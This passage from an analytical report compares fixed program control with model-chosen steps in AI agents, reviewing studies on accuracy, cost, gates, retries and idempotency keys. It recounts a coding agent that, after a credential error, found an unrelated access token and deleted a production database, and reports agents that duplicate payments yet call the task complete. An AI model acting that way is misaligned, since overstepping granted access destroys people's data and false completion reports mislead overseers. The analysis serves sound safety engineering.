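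These concessions can apply to only part of a task. OpenAI lists refund approval among the jobs that suit an agent, because it calls for judgment about exceptions. Anthropic also considers customer support a good fit, but notes that software can issue the refunds "programmatically". Comet wants a person to confirm any refund before it goes out. A shop could follow all three by using code that blocks the payment tool until a person approves the refund, and leaving the conversation and investigation to the model.

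## Does fixed control flow make agents more reliable, and what does it cost?

A fair test of fixed control flow gives the same model the same tasks and tools, and changes only whether the program or the model picks the next step. METR's data can't provide that comparison. Few researchers have run such a test, and which approach does better can depend on how they measure success.

### COBOL programs under both kinds of control

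Lwin and Kumar came closest to this design when they compared two versions of a system for translating COBOL into Python. Both versions had the same prompts, sampling settings, time limits and source programs, and the same six tools, which could read, write and list files, fetch web pages, run commands and handle version control. In the fixed version, a program applied the model's edits, validated the result and ran the tests, always in that order. In the other version, the model chose the steps and decided when to stop.

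The researchers tested three models from 2025 on a public suite of 382 COBOL programs, which average about 1,200 lines and come with tests. They translated each program several times, though they don't say how many, and calculated four measures. *Accuracy* is the share of tests on which the translation gives the same output as the original. The *success rate* is the share of runs that finish without errors and pass every test. The other two measure how accurate the bad runs are, using the 5th percentile of accuracy across a program's runs and the average accuracy of its worst tenth of runs.

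| Model | Who controls the order | Accuracy | Success rate | 5th percentile | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | program | 96.6% | 90.2% | 95.9% | 95.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | model | 96.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | program | 96.9% | 91.0% | 96.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | model | 96.4% | 93.7% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | program | 96.1% | 87.2% | 95.1% | 94.3% |
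| Grok Code Fast 1 | model | 95.8% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 93.4% |

With every model, the program did better on accuracy and on both measures of bad runs, while model control had the higher success rate. Both can be true because accuracy gives partial credit. A successful run passes all its tests, so it has an accuracy of 1. If *s* is the success rate and *f* the average accuracy of the failed runs, the overall accuracy is *a* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*f*, which gives

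*f* = (*a* − *s*) / (1 − *s*).

With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, failed runs passed 66% of their tests (*f*) under the program and 43% under model control. Out of 1,000 translations, the program would therefore produce 90 failures that pass about two thirds of their tests, and the model would produce 63 that pass fewer than half. Across the three models, *f* was 65–70% under the program and 43–56% under model control.

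One possible reason is that a model that chooses its own next step can keep trying to repair code after a fixed program would have stopped. These extra repairs sometimes fix the last error and sometimes break code that mostly worked. Lwin and Kumar didn't test this explanation.

The success rate matters more for code that goes straight into use, because a translation that fails any of its tests is not ready. Programmers who finish the failed translations by hand might prefer the fixed order, which leaves them more programs to repair but less to fix in each. The paper's abstract mentions accuracy, bad runs and cost but omits the success rate, the only measure on which the model did better.

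The advantage in bad runs is also small, and much of it comes from the higher average. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 5th percentile is 0.7 points below the average when the program controls the order and 0.6 points below it when the model does, so the fixed order didn't make the runs more consistent. Only Grok Code Fast 1 shows a clear difference, with a gap of 1.0 points under the program and 1.7 under the model.

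Such small gaps suggest that repeated runs of the same program usually ended similarly. If so, the model's lead in success rate, between 1.6 and 3.4 points, may come from only 6 to 13 of the 382 programs. The paper's test counts also contain an error, since they list 154 failed tests in total for the fixed order but 201 for one group of programs alone.

The difference in cost is much larger. On complex groups of programs, the model-controlled version often used 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per successful translation, while the fixed version used about 400,000 to 700,000. For programs that process sequential files, a successful translation cost more than $140 with the model-controlled version and about $40 with the fixed version.

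A team could run the fixed order first and rerun only the failures under model control. At those prices, this would cost roughly $54 per program if one program in ten failed. Lwin and Kumar didn't try this combination, so we don't know how many of the failures the second run would fix.

### Plans that an agent writes and then leaves

In the COBOL system, the developers knew the right order in advance. When a model writes a new plan for each task, it might be enough to put the plan in the prompt and trust the agent to follow it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested this by comparing three conditions:

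1. An ordinary ReAct loop works without a written plan.
2. The model writes a plan, and the same loop receives it as text that it can ignore.
3. The model names a type of plan, and ordinary code passes the task to an executor that enforces that type.

There are four types of planning. A *predefined* plan fixes every step before the run. A *sequential* plan runs one step at a time, and the model may revise the remaining steps after each. A *hierarchical* plan divides the task into subgoals and gives them to workers. In a *search*, the model writes several plans, the executor runs each from a fresh start, and a model acting as judge picks the best result. The last three types fix only an outer routine, within which the model still makes many of the choices.

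The researchers tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, on tasks from four benchmarks. ALFWorld, the text game used in the ReAct experiments, supplied 134 household tasks, and SWE-bench Verified supplied 500 software faults. The web tasks came from Mind2Web (1,341) and WebArena (204). The next table shows the share of runs in the second condition that kept the declared order. Each range spans the results for the three models.

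| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

Longer plans usually fared worse, partly because they have more steps to miss. A run counted as keeping the order only if it performed every step that the software could match to an action. The measure also penalizes sensible changes. If an agent planned to search the countertop and then the cupboard, but found the mug on the countertop, not opening the cupboard would count as breaking its plan.

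The percentages are rough, because even people found it hard to judge whether a run had followed its plan. Two annotators agreed on 71 of 100 ALFWorld runs (a kappa of only 0.35), and the software agreed with each of them about as often.

Leaving the plan didn't always mean failing the task either. With DeepSeek, 27% of the ALFWorld runs kept the declared order but 48% solved the task, so at least roughly a fifth of all runs succeeded without keeping to that order. This is harmless for a household chore, but if the skipped step were a manager's approval, the refund shop would count the same run as a serious failure.

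### How much of the gain came from extra attempts

Enforcement raised success a great deal in some cases. These are the results for DeepSeek:

| Condition | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Loop without a plan | 44% | 38% |
| Loop with the plan as text | 48% | 36% |
| Best enforced type of plan | 92% | 44% |

On SWE-bench, the loop did slightly worse with a plan than without one, so the gain over an ordinary loop was 6 points, not 8. The scores in the last row also benefit from hindsight, because Oota and colleagues ran all four types on every task and then reported the best, which was search on ALFWorld and the hierarchical type on SWE-bench. When DeepSeek chose the type itself, it scored 72% on ALFWorld and 42% on SWE-bench.

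Budgets were equal per attempt but not per task. Every run could take at most 24 actions, and each model had the same limit on text per turn in all conditions. But a search with DeepSeek ran 3.3 plans per ALFWorld task on average, each from a fresh start, so it could take about three times as many actions as the loop. Hierarchical plans also generally used more model calls and more text than the loop.

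The researchers tested how much the extra attempts mattered by running the ordinary loop three times per task and having the same judge pick the best result. On ALFWorld, this raised DeepSeek's score from 44% to 53%, far below 92%. Even with a perfect judge, DeepSeek would have reached only 60%. Extra attempts therefore explain less than a fifth of the gain for DeepSeek, but about half for Qwen. On SWE-bench, three loop runs with a judge scored 41%, close to the 44% for hierarchical plans.

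Search also needs an environment that can start over, which rules out steps such as payments.

Comparing predefined plans with the ordinary loop is the clearest test of fixed steps, because each gets one attempt and neither has workers or a judge. Predefined plans scored higher in seven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark and lower in five. Their largest gain was for Gemma on ALFWorld, from 11% to 52%. On Mind2Web, SWE-bench and WebArena, DeepSeek had the highest score of the three models with the ordinary loop, and a predefined plan lowered its score on all three benchmarks.

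### Structure helps weaker agents more

*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern for agents that answer questions about data, though the structure it added was a team of agents rather than a fixed order of steps. Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, the team helped most where a single agent had scored worst (a rank correlation of −0.65). Models that tended to answer before investigating gained 27.5 points, and more than half of that gain came from tasks they had first answered without using any tool.

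Some of this correlation is expected, because an agent that already scores 90% can gain at most 10 points, and a low score that is partly due to bad luck tends to rise on a second measurement. Still, it suggests a quick check that a developer can do before adding structure, which is to count how often the agent skips the steps that the structure would enforce.

Agentless, an early system for fixing software faults, ran three fixed stages: locating the fault, repairing it and validating the repair. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), this worked better than letting an agent plan as it went. Later coding models are much better at running their own loops, so the result is weak evidence about them.

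*SafeOrchestrate* (2026) gives more recent support for structure. It describes a system in which models control connected devices, with added checks while the agent runs. It reports better reliability than with the model alone, especially on tasks that involve a set order, a triggering event or several devices. The researchers haven't yet separated the effect of the checks from that of their other changes.

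### The OSWorld result

Qi and colleagues offer as evidence for writing the control flow in code their agent's score on OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 86.8% with a limit of 15 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its own scored 72.1%. The best entry they took from the public leaderboard in June 2026 scored 80.4% with a limit of 100 steps.

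These overall scores don't cover the same tasks. The 86.8% is for the three areas the agent was built for: the Chrome browser, the operating system, and tasks that involve several applications. The leaderboard's overall scores must include other tasks, because one of its models, Kimi K2.6, scored below Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all three areas but slightly higher overall (73.1%).

A comparison within each area is fairer, and the agent still wins:

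| Area | Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the leaderboard | Qi and colleagues' agent, same model |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 78.5% | 93.5% |
| Several applications | 60.2% | 80.0% |
| Operating system | 91.7% | 100.0% |

Gains of 8 to 20 points with the same model are substantial, but they can't be credited to control flow alone. The two systems may also differ in their prompts, their tools and how they read the screen. One step of a program can contain several model calls, so the limits of 15 and 100 may not measure the same thing. Qi and colleagues don't report a test that isolates the effect of control flow, which would require running their own agent with everything unchanged except that the model chooses the steps.

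Comparing whole systems can be misleading about the effect of fixed control flow. *StructureClaw* (2026) reports that nine models completed 82.9% of runs with the full workflow of its structural engineering system and 22.0% in a generic mode. The full workflow also supplied engineering guidance and stricter validation. When the researchers gave the same engineering capabilities to OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, it succeeded about as often but needed more tool calls and more time. Most of the 61-point gap therefore probably came from the engineering knowledge, while the fixed workflow made the runs shorter.

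### Comparisons that favor the model

In other tests, more code made the agent worse. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) compared ways of guiding customer service agents. Orchestration raised task success only when an imperfect search supplied the agent's documents. A coded state machine lowered success both in that case and when the agent received the right documents.

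*NeuroPilot* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses a model to help prepare brain scans for research. Its developers replaced the model's decisions with keyword rules and left the rest of the pipeline unchanged. The model classified 96.3% of 2,732 series of scans correctly, compared with 86.4% for the rules. The model also sent the data of all 1,720 subjects to the right processing steps, while the rules did so for 81.0%.

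The first result is about judgment inside a step, which Qi and colleagues would leave to a model anyway. The second concerns control flow, but the paper notes that any faithful implementation of its routing policy would score 100%. The rules lost because they were badly written and regularly misrouted damaged inputs, such as recordings that had been cut short. Putting decisions in code carries that risk, but once a developer finds such an error, one correction fixes it for every later run.

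In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026), the model Qwen3-Coder succeeded more often at repairing the code behind published studies as an agent than in a workflow built from prompts. The paper attributes the difference to both interaction and control, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting the model choose its steps.

*Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes a team that builds research agents for recommender systems and moved away from a fixed design. Engineers had written the sequence of reading, checking and repair in code, and new kinds of source material often forced them to add another branch. They then let the agent choose what to read and how to revise, but kept permissions, budgets and output checks in code. The new agent sometimes kept reading without committing to a proposal, or reopened a broad investigation after a minor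 comment, so the team added one fixed rule requiring the agent to submit a complete proposal before it starts revising. This is development experience, not a controlled test, but the work is open-ended, which is where supporters of model control expect fixed branches to fail.

### What fixed control flow costs

Fixed control flow saved money in the COBOL study, but it may not always do so. In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026), an agent loop cost about 40% as much as a workflow with several agents when both used Claude Opus 5. Both produced the same files in about the same time per file. The comparison covers only one run of each, so the exact figure could easily change.

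The results are compatible because a workflow can fix the order of steps and still use many agents, each of which needs its own context. In the same project, a loop that enforced its rules in software cost less than one that included them only as guidance. So enforcing an order can save money by preventing detours, but splitting the work among more agents can cancel the savings.

*When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) distinguishes two ways to compare costs. Researchers can give each design the same budget and see which performs better, or let each design run normally and ask whether better results justify the extra spending. Lwin and Kumar used the second method. The paper reports that in earlier research, a single agent matched or beat several multi-agent designs when their reasoning budgets were equal.

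A task costs the least to run when code handles all of it. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) estimates that a task uses 10,000–50,000 tokens when agents orchestrate it, and 1,000–5,000 when code fixes the steps and a model only interprets or classifies. A fully coded task uses none. The paper proposes turning successful agent runs into such code, which saves money only if similar tasks recur often enough to cover the cost of the conversion.

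Fixed control flow also takes work to build and maintain. Wei estimates that a minimal version of Graph Harness would take 3,300–6,500 lines of code, compared with 300–500 for a simple agent loop. Qi and colleagues report only about 150 lines for the top-level loop of each of their two agents. The figures differ partly because Graph Harness has to schedule any valid plan and handle its failures, while each 150-line loop serves one kind of task. A shop that wants only the refund program could probably write it in an afternoon, but would have to change it whenever the refund procedure changed.

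### Whether anyone measured harmful actions

Lwin and Kumar measured correctness and cost, and Oota and colleagues measured task success and whether agents followed their plans. Neither team counted harmful actions. In the COBOL experiment, a run that deleted an unrelated file but passed every test would have counted as a success.

Researchers who do count such actions have mostly studied gates. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) tested agents that negotiate prices under rules such as a minimum price, with 50 cases in each condition:

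| Control | Cases with a violation | Valid agreements | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% | 3.1 |
| Rules in the prompt | 98% | 2% | 3.0 |
| Check on the minimum price only | 42% | 50% | 3.3 |
| Check on every action | 0% | 62% | 8.4 |
| Full system, with replanning after a block | 0% | 94% | 3.1 |

The zeros follow from the blocking itself, so the agreements are more informative. With blocking alone, the agents negotiated for many more rounds and often reached no valid deal. Help after a blocked action solved most of this problem. The difference between 94% and 98% is only two cases, so the prompt may have had no effect.

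Stricter rules can also stop most useful work. In *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) replayed recorded tool calls, with added faults and misuse, under five sets of rules. Between the loosest set and the strictest, the share of violations prevented rose from 0 to 68%, while task success fell from 36% to 7%. A violation count is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate.

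The customer-service comparison comes closest to measuring harm under a full program. It counted unauthorized writes, which are changes the agent made to a customer's records before verifying the customer's identity. Guidance and coded gates reduced these writes only for models that had been making them. For a model that already verifies identities reliably, a gate still guarantees that verification comes first, but a test of ordinary size may find no difference.

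*SafeOrchestrate* also has a layer that enforces safety constraints across rules, but demonstrates it only on a worked example because most of its test tasks had no such constraints. All these counts exclude any harm that no written rule covers.

### An experiment with seven groups

Wei's proposed experiment would add one feature of Graph Harness at a time, to see which of them improves results. It has seven groups:

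| Group | How the agent chooses and runs steps | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | A leading agent loop with planning prompts | The model replans inside the loop |
| G1 | A bare agent loop | The model continues from the history |
| G2 | A loop that first writes a plan | The model continues or replans |
| G3 | A loop that must follow its plan, one step at a time | The enforcing software handles recovery |
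| G4 | A fixed graph with a scheduler | Retry |
| G5 | The same graph and scheduler | Retry, then adjust the step |
| G6 | The same graph and scheduler | Retry, adjust, then make a new plan |

Each group would attempt the same 50 tasks ten times, for a total of 3,500 runs. All the groups would use the same model and tools. Each task would have a limit of ten minutes and 100,000 tokens, so no group could win just by making more attempts. The tasks range from chains of one to three steps, where Wei expects the graph to add mostly overhead, to branching tasks with nine or more steps.

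The difference between neighboring groups is supposed to measure the gain from one feature. G2 minus G1 is the gain from planning, G3 minus G2 the gain from enforcing the plan, and G4 minus G3 the gain from the graph. The last two differences measure local repairs and replanning. Wei then adds the five gains to get the total:

(G2 − G1) + (G3 − G2) + (G4 − G3) + (G5 − G4) + (G6 − G5) = G6 − G1.

The middle terms cancel, so this equation holds whatever the scores are. It can't confirm that each difference measures a separate contribution.

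Suppose a bare loop solves 40% of the tasks, a loop with a plan 45%, the enforced loop also 45%, and a scheduler running a plan 65%. By this method, planning adds 5 points and the graph adds 20. But the scheduler would have nothing to run without a plan, so the 20 points come from the plan and the graph together. Wei recognizes the problem and suggests measuring the gain from the graph at several levels of planning quality. That would require more groups, for example a strong and a weak planner, each tested with both a loop and a scheduler.

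Wei writes that each row adds exactly one feature, but the step from G3 to G4 changes the scheduler, the structure of the plan and the recovery rules together. If G3 and G4 scored the same, parallel steps might have helped while weaker recovery did as much damage. Fifty tasks may also be too few to detect small effects. Each task counts for 2 percentage points, so a gap like those in the COBOL study could depend on one or two tasks.

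The groups also leave out two designs that matter to the wider argument: a program written by a developer, and an agent loop with gates in front of its risky tools. The planned measurements cover success, time, tokens and recovery actions, but not harmful actions. Adding the two missing designs and counting broken rules alongside completed tasks would let the experiment test whether a full program does better than a gated loop, and how the two compare in time and tokens.

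## Can the response to failure be decided in advance?

Three of the groups in Wei's proposed experiment use the same graph and scheduler and differ only in what happens after a failure. In an agent loop, the model chooses the response. Supporters of fixed control flow want developers to write the responses beforehand, so that a failing run ends within a known time and doesn't repeat a dangerous step.

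### What happens when nothing limits the model

A model that keeps getting an error can keep making the same call. In *SciAgentGym* (2026), a test of agents that use scientific tools, weaker models often repeated similar tool calls without getting new information. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.55 tool calls per task and got 23.4% of the answers right, while GPT-5 averaged 3.41 calls and got 41.3% right.

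A cap on the number of turns ends such a loop, and the common agent frameworks offer one. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or a tool with no effective limit. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects, less than 1% of those searched, though their search software is known to miss some. Developers had left out the cap or put it in the wrong place. For example, a limit of ten turns on one agent doesn't help if an outer loop keeps restarting that agent.

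Some of these loops were ordinary program code. One project prompts a model for a plan repeatedly until the program can parse the answer, so the loop continues for as long as the model writes malformed plans. Moving the control flow into code therefore limits the number of attempts only if the developer sets a limit.

Giving up too early seems rarer among current models. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on simulated business services with planted faults. When a request had failed without taking effect, the agents still completed the task in 99% of runs.

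An agent that improvises its response to a failure can do serious damage. In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that sells software to car rental businesses. According to a report in the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. Instead of stopping to ask, it searched the code, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume contained the production database and its backups.

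Futurism warns that the founder's account relies heavily on the agent's explanation, so nobody can be sure why it deleted the volume. But Abdelwahab confirms on Railway's blog that the deletion request carried a valid token and that Railway's system executed it like any other. A retry limit would have made no difference, because the agent needed only one call. A rule that the agent must stop and ask a person after a credential error would have prevented the deletion, provided the agent couldn't get around it.

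### Retry, patch, replan

Wei proposes a ladder with three rungs:

| Rung | Errors it is meant for | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | network failures, timeouts | nothing; the same step runs again |
| Patch | output that fails its contract, authentication errors | the configuration of that step |
| Replan | a missing dependency, an invalid plan | the whole plan, in a new version |

After a failure, a diagnoser, which can be a set of rules or a model, recommends a retry, a patch or a new plan. The software makes sure these are tried in that order. It records each step as *pristine*, *retried* or *patched*, and rejects a patch for a step that hasn't been retried. It also rejects a new plan until every failed step has reached *patched*, even if the diagnoser recommends one after the first error. As with a gate, this works only if no other code can change the steps directly.

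This strictness is based partly on an observation from the survey of 70 projects. Wei noticed failure loops, in which an agent repeatedly tries to recover without making progress, in three of four graph systems and none of seven state machines. If the type of design made no difference, all three systems with loops would be graph systems only about 2% of the time.

The observation is still weak. Wei didn't measure it formally and accepts that other reviewers might classify the same projects differently. The published project list also has five graph systems and four state machines, so it isn't clear which eleven projects the comparison covers. If the pattern is real, it may be because many graph frameworks let an arrow point back to an earlier step, which creates a loop that is hard to see in the code. Graph Harness forbids such arrows, but LangGraph allows them, and 23 of the 68 endless loops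 that Hou and colleagues found were in projects built with LangGraph, though that may only reflect its popularity.

### A time limit for the refund agent

Wei also offers a proof that every run ends. Each step *v* has a time limit *τᵥ* and a retry budget *bᵥ*, and each wait for a person has a limit *T*. The whole run then takes at most

Σ *τᵥ*(*bᵥ* + 1) + Σ *T*,

where the first sum covers all the steps and the second covers the waits. The proof depends on the graph having no cycles. As long as some steps are unfinished, at least one of them isn't waiting for another unfinished step, so it can start, finish or run out of time. No step gets more than *bᵥ* + 1 attempts, and a finished step never starts again.

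The refund agent has five machine steps. If each allows two retries and 60 seconds per attempt, they take at most 5 × 60 × 3 = 900 seconds, or 15 minutes. If the manager has 24 hours to answer, the whole run ends within 24 hours and 15 minutes. The formula assumes that the steps run one after another, but the identity check runs alongside the order lookup, so the actual limit for the machine steps is 12 minutes. Any pauses between retries would add to these times.

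The proof has a gap. According to Wei's table of permitted state changes, a step that needs all its predecessors can leave the waiting state only when all of them have succeeded, so if the order lookup fails permanently, the refund computation waits forever. A scheduler can prevent this by cancelling every step that depends on a failed one.

The formula also leaves no time for extra attempts after a patch, so these must come out of the same retry budget. It covers only one plan version, and Wei sets no maximum number of versions, so a run in which every plan fails and leads to another has no overall limit.

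The advantage of the ladder over a capped agent loop is that the developer knows which responses can happen and in what order. Both are certain to end. An agent loop capped at 40 turns of at most a minute each, for example, stops within 40 minutes.

### A payment that timed out

Retrying a lookup after a timeout is harmless, but retrying a payment can make the shop pay twice. The agent receives the same error whether the request was lost, the confirmation was lost, or the service is still processing the payment.

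A careful agent checks the payment record before it pays again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes software that does this check automatically and repeats an action only if the first attempt had no effect. In Li's tests, the six strongest models usually checked on their own when told to do everything exactly once. When only the confirmation after a timeout was lost, they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs.

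Checking the record fails when the original request is still in progress. The record shows no payment, so the agent pays again, and then the original payment also goes through. The same six models duplicated the action in 56% of these runs, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. Across the tests, agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

Li proves that checking can't solve this problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in progress. If the payment request was lost for good, an agent that always completes the task must send it again within some time *T*. Now suppose the request is only slow, and the payment appears in the record after *T*. Until then, the agent can't tell this case from the first, so it sends a second request and the customer gets two refunds. A retry can also work by luck, so *RetryBench* (2026) scores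 whether the visible evidence justified a retry separately from whether the retry worked.

Waiting helps if the delay is short and known. When requests took 90 seconds to go through, a rule to wait two minutes before checking produced exactly one effect in 99% of runs. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting a full hour raised the figure only to 84%.

A badly chosen rule can do worse than the model's own judgment. Many software libraries automatically repeat a request after a timeout or server error. When Li put such a rule between the model and the services, with up to three retries, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The rule repeated requests before the model could check whether they had already gone through.

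### Idempotency keys

An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Marking a ticket as closed is idempotent, but sending money isn't. An idempotency key is a unique label that the client attaches to the payment request. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the original result without paying a second time. This makes the retry safe in all three cases.

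The refund program can create the key before the first attempt and reuse it:

```
key = "refund-" + request.id

repeat up to 3 times:
    result = pay(customer, refund, key)
    if result is final: stop

if no result is final: ask_colleague(request)
```

Li tested keys by letting agents attach one to every action that wasn't already safe to repeat. The agents used the keys in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. All the remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for instance by adding "retry1". With software that attached keys automatically and checked before repeating an action, every action happened exactly once in 99% of runs. So a rule fixed in advance can also do better than the model alone, as long as the service supports it.

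Some services don't require an idempotency key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines the two interfaces of ACP, a checkout protocol for agents. One requires a key for any request that changes a purchase. The other makes the key optional, so an agent can send a valid request without it, and repeating that request can repeat the payment.

Keys also expire. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out that the longest possible gap between two attempts has to fit within the time the service keeps the key. If a service keeps keys for 24 hours, the refund program's three one-minute attempts fit easily. But if the program crashes on Friday evening and resumes on Monday, the service would treat the retry as a new payment. A developer can calculate before the run whether the gap fits, but engineers usually rely on written advice, and no software checks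 whether it is followed.

Most of what a developer needs to know about repeating a step is available beforehand. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by how far they can be reversed, from those that change nothing outside the agent to those that nobody can undo at a reasonable cost. Wei likewise gives steps with serious side effects smaller retry budgets. For the refund agent, the rules might look like this:

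| Step | What a second attempt could do | Response to a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Verify identity, look up the order | nothing harmful | retry twice |
| Compute the refund | produce a different amount | retry before the manager sees it |
| Seek approval | send the manager a second request | keep the first request open |
| Pay | pay twice | retry with the same key, then ask a colleague |
| Notify the customer | send the message twice | retry once and accept the risk |

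### Undoing a step or holding it back

When a run fails halfway, some of its effects may need undoing. The saga pattern, which database researchers proposed in 1987, gives each step in a long transaction a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking. After a failure, the software runs these actions in reverse order. According to *POLAR* (2026), a system called SagaLLM has a model write the compensating actions when it builds the workflow, so the response exists before anything goes wrong. Another system, STRATUS, records its actions and uses a separate agent to undo them.

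Compensation doesn't erase what happened. If the shop pays twice, it can ask for the second payment back, but the customer may already have spent it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that a compensating action can itself time out, which leaves the agent with two unclear results.

It is safer to delay the effects until the rest of the work has passed its checks. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent prepare external actions but releases them only after validating the whole task. In *Agentic Transaction* (2026), a run similarly commits only if it meets the task's requirements, and otherwise its effects have to be reversed or compensated. Delaying effects suits the refund agent, whose payment and message come last anyway. It doesn't work when a later step needs the result of an earlier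 effect, as when an agent needs the booking number from a flight to reserve a seat. Even for refunds, the payment could go through after release while the message fails.

Railway also began delaying more deletion requests after the PocketOS incident. Tom's Hardware reports that requests from programs had previously taken effect immediately and could not be undone. Railway recovered the PocketOS data and extended its existing 48-hour delay to these requests, so an agent can still make the same mistake, but people have two days to reverse it.

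Such a delay has to survive a restart of the software that manages it. Durable execution is designed for this. It saves finished results, as Claude Code's workflows do, so that a run can resume after a crash. Abdelwahab explains in another post that Railway schedules its delayed deletions with Temporal, a durable execution system. InfoQ's *Runtime-Agnostic AI Workflows* (2026) notes that saving results this way makes runs too heavy for quick experiments in which developers test a model's output many times.

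Durable execution doesn't remove the need for keys. If the program crashes after making a payment but before saving the result, it will resume with no record of the payment and pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, lists duplicate effects after a restart as a known failure. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back.

### When the plan itself is at fault

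The first two rungs of Wei's ladder help only if the plan is sound. Wei gives an example in which a planner requires two alternative patches to succeed, although only one of them can work. The software retries the patch that cannot work, then changes its configuration, and only then asks for a new plan. Wei says this wastes time and tokens, but a useless retry can also do harm. An authentication error calls for a configuration change, the second rung, but the rule against skipping rungs requires a retry first. If the password is wrong, repeated attempts may lock the account.

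Wei's rules also conflict with each other. A missing dependency is supposed to lead to a new plan, but the counter rejects a new plan until the software has retried and patched the step. This kind of error also puts the step permanently in the state *failed*, so the software can't retry or patch it. Taken literally, the rules block a new plan in the cases that need one. Elsewhere, Wei allows a rung to count as exhausted when an error can't be patched. A developer could advance the counter in such cases, but the published counter doesn't include this.

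The simplest reply is to let certain errors skip rungs. A developer could send a missing dependency straight to the planner and a wrong password straight to a person. The time limit for a plan version would still hold, because the proof uses the time limits, the retry budgets and the absence of cycles, but not the order of the rungs. The rule against skipping does stop the planner from replacing the plan after every network error, but a limit on the number of plans would also restrict this.

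Another weakness of the ladder is that a patch can change a step's configuration, which includes its action. A model proposing a patch could therefore replace "read the volume" with "delete the volume". An agent like the one at PocketOS could have followed the ladder and still deleted the database on the second rung. To prevent this, the developer has to restrict patches, for example to changing the arguments of a call or choosing from a list of approved alternatives.

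A run can also stop on time and satisfy the termination theorem without stopping safely. If the payment times out on all three attempts, the scheduler marks the step as failed after three minutes, even though the customer may have received the money. If the manager never answers, the run ends after a day and the customer hears nothing.

Developers can deal with this by planning how a task ends as carefully as its steps. Zhu and colleagues keep "unknown" as a separate outcome, so that software doesn't report a payment with an unclear result as either done or failed, and they allow the agent to hand the task to a person. Asking a person worked well in Li's tests. When an action left no record that the agent could check, the strongest models asked a human operator in 87% of runs where the action had taken effect or was still in progress. They duplicated these actions less often (13%) than actions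 with a record (28–31%), because the record was sometimes misleading. However, the simulated operator always knew the truth and answered within 15 minutes, and a shop can't expect that from its staff on a Saturday night.

How much of the recovery a program can handle depends on how well its developer knows the services involved. Zhu and colleagues compared a planner that searched ahead for the best recovery with three simpler policies, none of which used a language model to choose actions. All four approaches, including the planner, ran without one and completed 28 of 37 test cases. But the researchers had given the software every possible behavior of each service in advance, including how long a delayed request might take. Few developers know that much about a payment provider, and nobody could list in advance every error that a coding agent might meet.

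For errors that nobody foresaw, the program can let a model choose among responses that a separate check permits. Zhu and colleagues tested two models this way on 58 paired runs. The models completed 9 runs when given only the evidence and 30 when software also recommended the next action. In both conditions, the same check screened every proposed action and prevented any new rule violations, even when the model proposed a bad action.

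## What happens when the plan is wrong?

Code that runs a plan exactly as written also runs the plan's mistakes. A program can respond when a step times out, because the step reports an error, but a mistake in the plan may not produce one. Every step can succeed and the result can still be wrong.

### What a planner can get wrong

Wei lists five mistakes that a planner can make in Graph Harness: a missing dependency, an unnecessary one, the wrong kind of join, steps that are too fine, and steps that are too coarse. A planner can also omit a step or pursue the wrong goal.

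Before a run, Graph Harness checks the form of the plan. It rejects a plan if the arrows form a cycle, if a step has no route from a starting step, if a join has too few predecessors, or if a step has no output contract. It also rejects plans that run steps with serious side effects speculatively in parallel. These checks require no knowledge of the task, so a plan can pass them even if it makes a payment that should have waited for a manager.

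| Mistake | Example | When software catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle, unreachable step or missing contract | the payment and the notification wait for each other | before the run |
| Missing dependency, where the later step needs the earlier result | the refund computation doesn't wait for the order lookup | during the run, if the step can't work without the result |
| Missing dependency, where only the order matters | the payment doesn't wait for the manager | before the run if somebody wrote a rule about it, otherwise never |
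| Needless dependency | the order lookup waits for the identity check | never |
| Join waits for all when one is enough | two alternative patches both have to succeed | during the run, when one patch keeps failing |
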